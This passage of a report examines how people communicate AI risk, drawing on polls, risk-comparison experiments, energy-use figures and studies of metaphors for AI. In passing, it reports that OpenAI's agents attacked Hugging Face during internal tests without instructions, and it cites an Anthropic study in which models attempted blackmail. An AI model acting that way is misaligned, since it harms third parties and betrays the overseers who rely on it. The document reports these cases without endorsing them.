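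So safety research grew much faster than ethics research, but ethics did not shrink overall. We can't tell from these figures whether it would have grown faster if safety had not become so popular. Most of the safety papers were not about extinction. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while almost three-quarters covered interpretability (the study of how models work inside), attempts to make models misbehave, or training methods. Silva has stronger evidence about what safety research leaves out. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The definitions explain part of this gap, because they put most work on social bias under ethics. But Silva also looked for race in every paper classed as safety or ethics, and found it in only eight of the safety papers.

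Research money is harder to trace. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on current harms. The first sum is about three times the second, but showing that money moved from one cause to the other would require evidence that particular donors changed their minds.

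### Whether the public worries too much about AI

People who complain of distraction often assume that the public is already preoccupied with AI. Independent polls show widespread unease about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 52% of US adults in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 41% of American respondents expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, while 27% expected it to go too far.

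But a person can be uneasy about AI and still care more about the price of food. Every month, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words rather than from a list. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% named inflation and 10% named immigration. The category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew 1%. It had not risen above 1% since March, even after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Some people who fear that AI will take their jobs may have answered "unemployment" instead, but that category also drew only 1%.

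Surveys that give people a list of problems can produce a very different result. GZERO Media (2026) describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, in which just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers. This is compatible with Gallup's result, because the survey asked about the future, let people choose several concerns, and covered mostly countries outside North America. Many people may expect AI to become a serious problem without thinking it is the most serious one today.

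AI can also be missing from a ranking because pollsters didn't ask about it. Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026) lists 13 problems, and AI is not among them. The list therefore isn't evidence that Americans think AI is unimportant.

Polls by advocacy groups mostly measure agreement. The AI Policy Institute, which favours binding safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The second statement combines two claims, so a person who simply wanted Congress to pay attention might have accepted both. Agreeing also requires no trade-off, so everyone who agreed could still base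 their vote on another issue, such as inflation.

These results make it hard to argue that Americans as a whole give AI too high a priority. That argument is easier to make from the international survey, but whether a third of people is too many depends on how large the risks are. The American polls explain why campaigners look for familiar themes, since most voters already agree with them but very few put AI first.

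### Jobs and children as arguments for catastrophe rules

The second reason for starting from present harms is that they may make the larger risks worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that social and political problems caused by today's AI could magnify other existential risks. For example, a country whose citizens can no longer agree on basic facts may respond badly to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. In that case, reducing misinformation would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

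People on both sides of the debate over extinction risk have proposed starting from present harms. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan take extinction seriously and argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay sceptical of superintelligent AI, argues that focusing on present concerns could unite people with different interests and also counter longer-term risks. One of its examples is someone connecting a flawed, not very intelligent system to nuclear weapons.

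One objection is that this strategy can be dishonest. Suppose a campaigner wants to limit the training of powerful models because she fears extinction, but she learns from message tests that parents respond best to stories about children harmed by chatbots. If she presents the limit as a child-safety law, she hides its main purpose from the parents who support it. They may feel deceived when they find out, and trust her less when she warns them about something else.

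The strategy may also produce the wrong rules. A law that makes chatbots check their users' ages might protect children, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because that happened during internal tests that involved no customers. Retraining workers does nothing to keep AI under control. After passing such measures, lawmakers may believe they have dealt with AI and move on. Hoes and Gilardi's test does not settle this worry, because it measured whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, not the reverse.

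Local opposition to data centres depends on the rules that come with them. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres with no AI-specific rules. Only 38% chose the ban when the alternative came with a package of rules that included safety requirements, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. A campaigner who relied only on local anger might win a ban that moves the computers to another county. The package was more popular than the ban, but the poll can't show which part of it persuaded people.

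Defenders of the strategy can reply that the campaigner may honestly promote one rule for two purposes. Nature's editors, who wanted less talk of extinction, asked companies to test their products rigorously before release and to give the data to independent regulators. Someone who fears a catastrophe could support the same rule for a different reason. Legal liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers could also reduce both kinds of risk. The campaigner can be open about her main concern by telling parents that a testing rule would protect their children and that she also wants it to catch more dangerous failures.

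Some evidence suggests that she would lose little by saying so. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. The institute told them that the standards would address the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The institute is an advocacy group and the question was its own, so the exact margin deserves caution, but the result gives no sign that voters reject such rules when they know the purpose.

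The reply works only if the reason the campaigner gives is enough to justify the rule. Parents who support independent testing of chatbots get a benefit for their children even if no catastrophe was ever likely. But a limit on training might not help their children, because it would leave the chatbots already on sale unchanged, so the campaigner should argue for that limit by citing the risk of catastrophe.

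## Whether comparisons with familiar risks inform people or provoke them

In the 1980s, a US right-to-know law pushed chemical companies to tell their neighbours what they released into the air. Plant managers had to explain figures such as a lifetime risk of 0.047, which mean little to most people. The obvious solution was to compare them with something familiar, and the industry's trade association commissioned a manual on how to do so, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* by Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988). It sorts comparisons into five ranks, from those neighbours should accept most readily to those most likely to anger them. People who tell the public that AI is safer than driving or more dangerous than flying face the same problem as the plant managers.

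### Five ranks of comparison

The chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* explains that a comparison ranks lower the more it sounds as if the manager has already decided for the neighbours that the risk is acceptable. The order has little to do with accuracy. Comparing this year's emissions with last year's lets the neighbours judge the risk for themselves. But a manager who tells a public meeting that the emissions are less dangerous than the drive there also seems to be claiming that a smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that people who drive have lost their right to object. Neither claim follows, because people choose to drive and control the car, but they did not choose the emissions.

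The table gives an example of each rank. Covello and colleagues wrote only about chemical plants, so the AI examples are inferences from their definitions, and the figures in them are invented.

| Rank | What the speaker compares | Chemical plant | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two dates, with a standard, or as different experts estimate it | The risk is 40% lower than before the plant installed scrubbers | A model gives dangerous instructions in 2% of test conversations, down from 4% last year |
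| 2 | Doing something and not doing it, alternative solutions, or the same risk elsewhere | The risk with new emission controls, and without them | How many novices complete a laboratory task with AI, and without it |
| 3 | An average and a peak, or one source and all sources of a harm | Emissions would raise a town's yearly lung cancer cases from 500 to 500.15 | Cloned voices account for 3% of a city's fraud |
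| 4 | A risk and its costs or benefits, or another specific cause of the same harm | Emissions cause less lung cancer than natural radon | A medical chatbot misleads some patients but helps many more |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Emissions are less dangerous than driving | A chatbot is less likely to harm a child than the drive to school |

Even within the fifth rank, some comparisons are worse than others. Covello and colleagues thought that comparing emissions with peanut butter, which can contain a natural carcinogen, might be worse than comparing them with driving without a seatbelt. People already know that driving without a seatbelt is dangerous, but a manager who tells mothers that his plant is safer than their children's peanut butter sandwiches will seem patronising. Covello and colleagues did not forbid such comparisons, because a speaker sometimes has no better way to make the point.

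### Tests of the ranking

The ranking was based on experience rather than experiments. Two years later, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four diverse groups of people to judge 14 statements written for the manual as examples of its categories. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the predicted order.

Slovic, Kraus and Covello, two of whom had co-written the manual, replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They were particularly surprised that people had rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly well, and offered two possible reasons. The participants had imagined advising a manager in a town where nobody was angry with him. The statement was also explicitly meant only to put the risk in context, not to argue that anyone should accept it.

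Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, tested both explanations by giving over 200 New Jersey residents either the original calm scenario or one with a local conflict and an unfamiliar manager. Neither scenario produced the predicted ranking, and people's preferences varied so much that no single ranking could have described them all.

*Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) tested the other explanation by adding a blunt sentence to some of the comparisons: "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." If the manual's reasoning was right, this should have annoyed people. But the 303 participants rated the comparisons no worse with the sentence than without it, and were equally likely to think that the manager was trying to persuade them. The one sign of the predicted resentment was that people who read about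 a conflict and saw the added sentence found the factory's risk less acceptable than people who read about a calm town.

These studies are fairly good evidence that the ranking doesn't predict which comparisons people will like. They are weaker evidence about real disputes, because people reading about an imaginary factory don't have children living next to it. Sandman has since conceded that research did not support all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stands by its advice on the worst comparisons, especially when people are already outraged.

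### The asbestos trial

Ratings of a comparison do not show whether it changes anyone's mind about the risk. To examine this, Slovic and colleagues recruited 117 people through a newspaper advertisement to act as jurors in an invented case about a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. The jurors had to decide whether the company had exposed students and staff to an unreasonable risk. All the jurors learned that attending the school for three years raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 per million, or about one in four million.

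One group received only this estimate. A second group also saw a table of lifetime deaths per million from other causes: 88,000 for smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 for a daily diet drink with saccharin, 11 for peanut butter and 4 for living in a brick house, which gives off a little radiation. An expert for the company added that he would let his own family attend the school. A third group saw all of this and then read a reply from an expert for the school.

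| Information | Jurors | Mean perceived risk (1–7) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Estimate and table | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Estimate, table and criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The table made the risk seem smaller and the company less guilty, but criticism from the school's expert cancelled both effects, even though he admitted that the risk might be very low. He argued that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, that asbestos brought the children no benefit, and that they had not chosen to be exposed. Perhaps jurors who called the risk "high" were partly judging whether the company had any right to impose it. But he also said that asbestos levels could rise during repairs, so some jurors may simply have stopped believing the estimate.

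The jurors who had received only the estimate then saw the table and answered again. Of these 30, 21 lowered their rating of the risk and nobody raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. A comparison can therefore convince people that a risk is small but not that it is acceptable.

The groups were small. If the 27 jurors who saw the unchallenged table had convicted at the same rate as those who did not see it, there would have been only six or seven more guilty verdicts. The jurors also read short statements instead of hearing a full trial, and Slovic and colleagues urged caution. In *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, Johnson (2002) repeated the experiment with the same materials and found the same two effects, but much weaker. People's general beliefs, such as how likely they thought a carcinogen was to cause cancer, had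 more influence than the table or the criticism. When the company's expert dismissed likely objections in advance, the later criticism changed fewer minds.

This last result matters for public debates about AI, where someone almost always disputes a reassuring comparison. A speaker who mentions the obvious objection first may keep more of the audience's support. But the company's expert in Johnson's experiment dismissed the objections, so his success does not show that people understood the issue better.

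### Feeling informed and being informed

The largest study of comparisons from all five ranks was about radioactive caesium in food after the Fukushima nuclear accident. For *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* (2016), Murakami, Nakatani and Oki surveyed 9,249 people in Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka almost five years after the accident. Some saw only the radiation dose from local food. Others also saw information such as the resulting cancer risk, the legal limit for food, the dose from a return flight to New York, or the risk from smoking.

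Participants said how well they understood the risk, then were asked how the chance of dying from a year's caesium intake compared with the chance of dying in a traffic accident that year. The correct answer was that the caesium risk was about a thousandth of the traffic risk. Every addition to the dose information made people more likely to feel that they understood the risk, but only one made them more likely to answer correctly. That addition gave the risk of cancer from the caesium together with the risk from smoking, and it raised the odds of a correct answer to 1.55 times those of people who saw only the dose. Comparing the dose with the legal limit, which belongs in the first rank, doubled the odds of feeling informed but did not improve the answers.

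Covello and colleagues had ranked comparisons with smoking lowest, but this comparison did not make people distrust the information. The result is less certain than the size of the survey suggests, because only about 300 people, all in Tokyo, saw the successful combination. The correct answer was also the smallest option, so anything that made the risk seem tiny would have improved the score. But the combination did not significantly change how large people said the risk was or whether they accepted it, which suggests that it taught them something about the number.

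Comparisons with driving can also affect decisions slightly. In *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues (2022) told 8,998 people in the United States and Britain about an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine that could, very rarely, cause serious blood clots. Comparing this risk with deaths on the road raised the share willing to take the vaccine by 2.4 percentage points (95% interval from almost zero to 4.7), from about 65%. A comparison with deaths from COVID-19 had no clear effect. Describing the risk as "very low" raised willingness by 3 points, but a writer who does this judges the risk for the reader more openly than one who makes a comparison.

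The people who would bear the vaccine's risk would also get its protection, whereas the schoolchildren gained nothing from asbestos. This may be why a comparison with driving is easier to accept from a doctor than from a factory owner. An AI company can be in either position. A patient who uses a medical chatbot takes a risk for her own benefit, but a pensioner tricked by a scammer using a cloned voice gets nothing in return.

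### What AI companies could compare

Some comparisons that seem to belong in the manual's first rank are harder to make for AI. Covello and colleagues recommended comparing emissions with a standard, and their examples were limits set by US government agencies. But an AI company that reports that its model is below a danger threshold may have chosen the threshold itself. The public can then learn from the comparison whether the company met its own threshold, but not whether that threshold is strict enough.

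Comparing a model with its predecessor requires using the same test, because otherwise an improvement may only mean that the test became easier. Experts' estimates also need to be about the same event. Hinton's figure, unlike Hubinger's, was for an AI takeover, which people could survive, and had no ten-year limit, so quoting the two side by side may make the experts appear to agree when they were estimating different things.

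Comparing a task with and without AI measures marginal risk. This kind of comparison belongs in the second rank because it helps people judge a choice, such as whether a company should release a model. People can learn from the results of the biology trial with novices without feeling that the speaker is telling them what to tolerate. "AI is safer than driving" is much less useful. It doesn't specify which harm it refers to, and it doesn't help a parent decide whether to let a chatbot advise her son, because driving isn't an alternative to using the chatbot.

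### Why the speaker's stake matters

A company that offers a reassuring comparison usually benefits if people believe it. The company also chose that comparison from many, and listeners cannot see the ones it left out. It could, for example, accurately report that its chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers than last year's model without mentioning that a rival's chatbot gives fewer still. Listeners therefore have good reason to discount the reassurance even if every figure is correct.

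Covello and colleagues advised managers to state their company's interest openly. Instead of asking for trust, a manager should point to inspectors, union safety committees and independent experts, including opponents, so that people don't need to rely on him. For an AI company, this would mean publishing its tests and letting outsiders repeat them. A later checklist, *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (Sandman, 1993), tells speakers to consider whether a comparison will seem self-serving, and whether they would find it useful or irritating if the risk concerned them.

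The manual shows how a client's interests can shape risk communication. Its appendices contain tables that compare many unrelated causes of death. Sandman recalls that the chemical industry had wanted these tables most, and that he, Covello and Slovic wrote the rest of the manual to soften them. He now considers the tables outdated and "all too likely to be misused".

In the Japanese survey, trust was associated with almost every other response. Only 17% of participants trusted the central government as a source of information. Their odds of accepting the risk were twice those of other participants, and they were more likely to answer the traffic question correctly. Murakami and colleagues did not assign trust at random, so it may not have caused these differences. People who were already calm about radiation may have found the government easier to trust.

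### The plane that half its engineers distrust

Campaigners also use familiar risks to alarm people. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They cited a 2022 survey of over 700 academics and researchers, and wrote that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI (quoted in Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn*, 2023).

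According to the forum post *Video Link*, Raskin made a slightly different claim on television, that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The two claims come from different questions in the survey, run by the research group AI Impacts. The essay's figure comes from a question about humanity's inability to control future AI systems. AI Impacts put this question to only some of the 738 participants, and 162 answered it, so "half" means about 81 people. The respondents had published at major machine-learning conferences, but most had not built the leading AI systems, whereas the engineers in the comparison had built the plane.

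A separate question asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind, and the median answer was 5%, half the 10% given for loss of control. But losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, if the wording or the choice of respondents can double the result, the 10% is only a rough indication of concern.

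The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the comparison "wildly misleading" because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". If a type of airliner made ten million flights and crashed twice, its accident rate would be one in five million, and anyone with the records could check it. If an engineer claimed that the risk was 10% per flight, 50 safe flights would almost rule that out, because a plane that dangerous would survive 50 flights only about once in 200 attempts. The AI estimates cannot be checked this way, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count and the survey question set no date by which the estimate could be tested.

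Giansiracusa is right about how people arrive at the two kinds of number, but the essay's comparison does not depend entirely on the 10%. If half the engineers said 10% and the other half said zero, the average would be 5%, and very few people would board the plane. The authors can fairly argue that serious disagreement among experts is a reason for caution. A prototype that has never flown would be a better comparison than an airliner, since its engineers would also have to rely partly on judgement. Most people would probably refuse to board that too.

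The passenger's choice is less like the public's. When Raskin described the plane on television, his interviewer replied, "Leave me at the gate!" The public can't opt out if AI companies carry on, which makes the real situation worse than the imagined one. But a cautious traveller can take a later flight, whereas a patient who hopes AI will find a cure may have no alternative. The question "Would you still board?" leaves out both differences and has an obvious answer, so Covello and colleagues' worry about deciding for the audience applies to alarming comparisons too. The experiments on factories, asbestos, food and vaccines all tested reassuring comparisons, so they provide little evidence of how readers respond to the plane.

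### A second of oven use and the electricity of Ireland

Comparisons can make AI's use of electricity seem either trivial or enormous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, as much as an oven uses in a little over a second. That August, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, less than a television uses in nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Both companies had an interest in making the figures sound small. Altman did not explain how he calculated his figure, and Google left out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. The figures also don't show how much an AI agent consumes when it works on a task for hours.

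Critics more often compare AI's total consumption with that of a country. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested such a message on 2,142 Americans. One text warned that adding AI to every Google search would consume 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, as much as Ireland. Another said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Some participants were told that the information came from a scientist, others that it came from a news article, and a control group read nothing.

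Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The warning lowered ratings by 29 points and the favourable text raised them by 21. The warning also increased support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by 5 points, although this result was statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Neither had an obvious financial stake, so people might respond differently to an AI company.

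Brodeur and colleagues did not test a version of the warning without the comparison to Ireland, so the comparison may have added nothing to the claim that AI uses a lot of electricity, especially as few Americans know how much Ireland uses. People who read either text felt slightly less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, perhaps because they realised how little they had known.

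The two kinds of figure are easier to judge together. If each prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, Google's figure, people would have to send about 330 billion prompts a day, or roughly 40 for every person on Earth, to use as much electricity in a year as Ireland. The warning must therefore have assumed far more energy per search than Google later reported for a prompt. But training models, making videos and running agents also use electricity, so a low figure for one text prompt does not show that AI's total consumption is small.

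The most useful figure depends on what the listener has to decide. Someone who sends 50 such prompts a day uses about 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what a one-kilowatt oven uses in four and a half hours, so giving them up would save little electricity. Someone whose town is considering a data centre needs to know how much power and water it would take from the local supply, especially on the hottest day of the year, and comparisons with an oven or Ireland do not provide that information.

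## Whether metaphors and human-like wording change what people believe

A writer can make AI seem dangerous just by calling it a genie, or harmless by calling it a tool. Many scholars think such wording affects what governments do as well as what people believe. In LawAI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and argued that analogies influence every stage of policy: which inventions attract support, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials understand those problems, and how courts apply the law.

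### How an analogy suggests a rule

Maas sorted the analogies into five groups by the aspect of AI they describe. The table gives one from each.

| What the analogy describes | Example | Rule or remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A product | Product safety rules |
| How AI works | A foundation that other companies build on | Liability for the developer if its faults spread into later products |
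| How people relate to AI | An animal | Rules on who answers for the damage it does, and perhaps protection from abuse |
| What people use AI for | An adviser | A legal duty to serve the user's interests |
| What side effects AI has | A "black swan", a rare disaster that few people foresee | Preparation for catastrophes that markets will not prevent |

Electricity and nuclear weapons both belong to the fourth group, but officials who compare AI to electricity will ask how its economic gains are shared, while those who compare it to nuclear weapons will worry about races between states. An analogy can also hide a problem. Maas warns that product safety rules do not cover risks that arise during development, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

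His claim is most convincing for courts, because a judge's choice of analogy can decide which law applies, even if it doesn't change how much the judge fears AI. US law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A company may get some of that protection if the judge likens its chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for the chatbot's false statements if the judge treats it as producing its own content.

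The evidence about opinion is weaker. The US military long described the internet as a "space" for conflict, like land, sea and air, and Maas thinks this supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. But officials who already wanted a larger military role may have chosen the word for that reason. An experiment can rule out this explanation by assigning the metaphor at random. Maas cites one from 2011 in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on policies modelled on public health. Most people in the virus group still favoured law and order.

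### What Americans compare AI with

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" to find out which metaphors the public uses. They recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and matched the sample to the US population by gender, ethnicity, education and age. After removing invalid answers, including some that ChatGPT had probably written, they had 11,790 metaphors. They grouped most of these into 20 types, first with software and then by hand.

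The most common types were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). About 4% of people chose a genie or similar figure, 1% a god and 0.5% a thief. None of the 20 types is a weapon, a disease or electricity, so the comparisons that dominate the debate over AI risk are not the ones most people use. However, the question asked how AI works, and people might have answered differently if asked what could go wrong with it.

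Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score each metaphor. For example, to judge whether "AI is a teacher" treats AI as human, they had a model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. The warmth that metaphors attributed to AI rose by 41% on average, but the competence they attributed to it fell by 8%, so a growing belief that AI is capable does not explain the increase in human-like metaphors.

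People's metaphors for AI were related to how much they trusted it. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor and its scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21%. The same additions raised the explained variation in willingness to use AI in future from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less, although only 57 people used the thief metaphor.

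These results don't show that metaphors can be used to manipulate trust, although *Metaphors for AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, treats them as evidence of this. A person who already trusts a chatbot may call it a friend for that reason, and Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot establish causation.

Professionals also choose descriptions that suit their purposes, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026). They analysed about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main disputes: whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from training on a huge scale, whether AI is a passive tool or something like a human colleague, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

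The interviewees used these descriptions to cope with practical difficulties, such as keeping up with the news, talking to colleagues and relatives, deciding who is responsible for harm, and weighing one goal against another. Anthis and colleagues conclude that a nuanced position is difficult to promote when people fall back on a description they already hold. These interviews can't establish whether that is also true of the public, but if it is, a new metaphor would have to compete with an old one that people find useful.

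### The same articles in two wordings

Much of the criticism of AI metaphors concerns anthropomorphic language, wording such as "thinks" or "wants" that credits AI with human traits. The linguist Emily Bender objects to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the model perceives things. Making Science Public describes a 2025 paper on radiology which argues that calling AI an "assistant" or "friend" shifts responsibility away from the doctors who should bear it. These criticisms imply that human-like wording changes what readers conclude about AI.

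Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on people in the United States with no background in computer science. They collected 900 responses between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 from people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about what they had read.

Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. The researchers prepared two versions of each set, with the same facts in both. In one version, they replaced verbs associated with people and reworded sentences in which AI acted by itself. For example, "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". One version of an article said that nobody fully understands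 how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks, which left 718 for the test of wording.

Participants answered questions before and after reading on five subjects:

- whether the user, the developer or the AI system is most responsible when something goes wrong
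- whether people could lose control of AI
- whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers and other workers
- how well safety tests can prevent harm
- whether AI is good or bad for society

These produced 13 measures. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how far each group's answers changed. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here, one hypothesis was that the wording made no difference, and the other was that it made some difference, typically about an eighth of the scale's length, or half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

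With the two kinds of system combined, the results for 12 of the 13 measures favoured no difference, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the thirteenth, on whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. For loss of control, the factor was 7.1, so someone who had thought a difference and no difference equally likely should now be about 88% confident that the wording made no difference. The three measures of responsibility had factors between 6.4 and 7.3, so readers of human-like wording did not noticeably shift blame from people to AI.

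The results for each system are less decisive. For recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no difference on ten measures and was inconclusive on three. For language models, it favoured no difference on seven and was inconclusive on six, including loss of control. The inconclusive result on loss of control matters because warnings about that risk are mostly about systems built on language models.

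Two earlier experiments cited by Hou and colleagues had similar results. In one, human-like descriptions did not affect people's trust in AI products overall. In the other, calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" had no overall effect on how people judged it.

### What one session cannot show

The evidence against a large immediate effect is much stronger than the evidence against a small one. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each system, assuming that any effect would be half as big, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They describe the results as generally consistent, and no measure shifted to favouring an effect. But only 5 of the 17 results that had favoured no difference still clearly did so. A quarter of a point could still matter if millions of people read such wording.

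Small effects might also build up. Suppose one article moved a reader by a hundredth of a point. No survey of this size would detect it, but a hundred such articles would move her by a whole point if the effects added up. The effects might instead fade within days, or stop growing once she got used to the wording. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to find out.

Participants had also encountered human-like descriptions of AI long before the experiment. Almost 89% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which calls itself "I" and answers in conversation. A few pages of careful wording may be too little to change how they already thought about AI, so the experiment cannot show what people would believe if journalists and companies had avoided human-like language from the start.

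The researchers chose explanatory articles because they argued neither for nor against AI. A campaigner might write that an AI system "wants" to avoid being switched off, which may affect readers more than "the model understands text" and is harder to reword without changing its meaning. "People used agents to attack Hugging Face" would follow the researchers' rule of describing AI as a tool, but it would wrongly suggest that someone had ordered the attack. Saying that the agents attacked without instructions doesn't imply that anyone ordered the attack or that the agents have human desires.

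### Changing the claims

The 97 people who read the warnings did change their minds on some questions. The warnings were excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models behaved like disloyal employees, such as by attempting blackmail. The table shows the average change in each group's answers on the three subjects measured on five-point scales.

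| Subject | Language models, human-like | Language models, plain | Recommendations, human-like | Recommendations, plain | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People could lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Safety tests can prevent harm | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety tests. These factors compare readers of the warnings only with their own earlier answers. However, the other four groups became slightly more positive on both subjects while readers of the warnings became clearly more negative, so answering a second survey is unlikely to have caused the change.

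Even people who had read the warnings agreed less afterwards that people may lose control of AI, probably because the questions had changed. The first survey asked, for example, whether people may come to rely too much on AI, while the second asked whether they may become unable to turn it off, which is harder to agree with. Hou and colleagues found the change in the warning group inconclusive. But agreement fell less in that group than in any other, so the warnings may have increased concern about control without this showing in the before-and-after comparison.

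The same row suggests that an article's subject can matter more than its verbs. Agreement fell by about 0.7 points among people who read about recommendation systems and by about 0.35 among people who read about language models, whichever wording they saw. Perhaps film suggestions made AI seem easier to control. The researchers did not set out to test this difference between subjects, so it needs confirming.

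The evidence favoured the warnings having no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers, or on their overall expectations about AI replacing workers. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised concern mainly about the harm they described. Hou and colleagues also report "strong evidence" that readers of the warnings used more human-like language when describing a chatbot conversation, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

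The difference between changing words and changing claims also matters when interpreting an older experiment. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Some read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Others read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both frames, and a fourth read neither.

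Participants read different claims about what AI will do, and the second frame, despite its name, did not mention Pandora or a box, so the experiment didn't test the metaphor. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the favourable claim and 2.41 after the alarming one. The difference was statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen reader of the favourable claim would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the alarming one about 55% of the time. Average support among people who read neither claim was 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group.

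Pictures alone also made no clear difference, even pictures of the Terminator, but they mattered somewhat in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when the favourable claim appeared with images of Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) when the alarming claim appeared with menacing robots from films. A frightening picture may therefore have little effect without text that states what to conclude from it.

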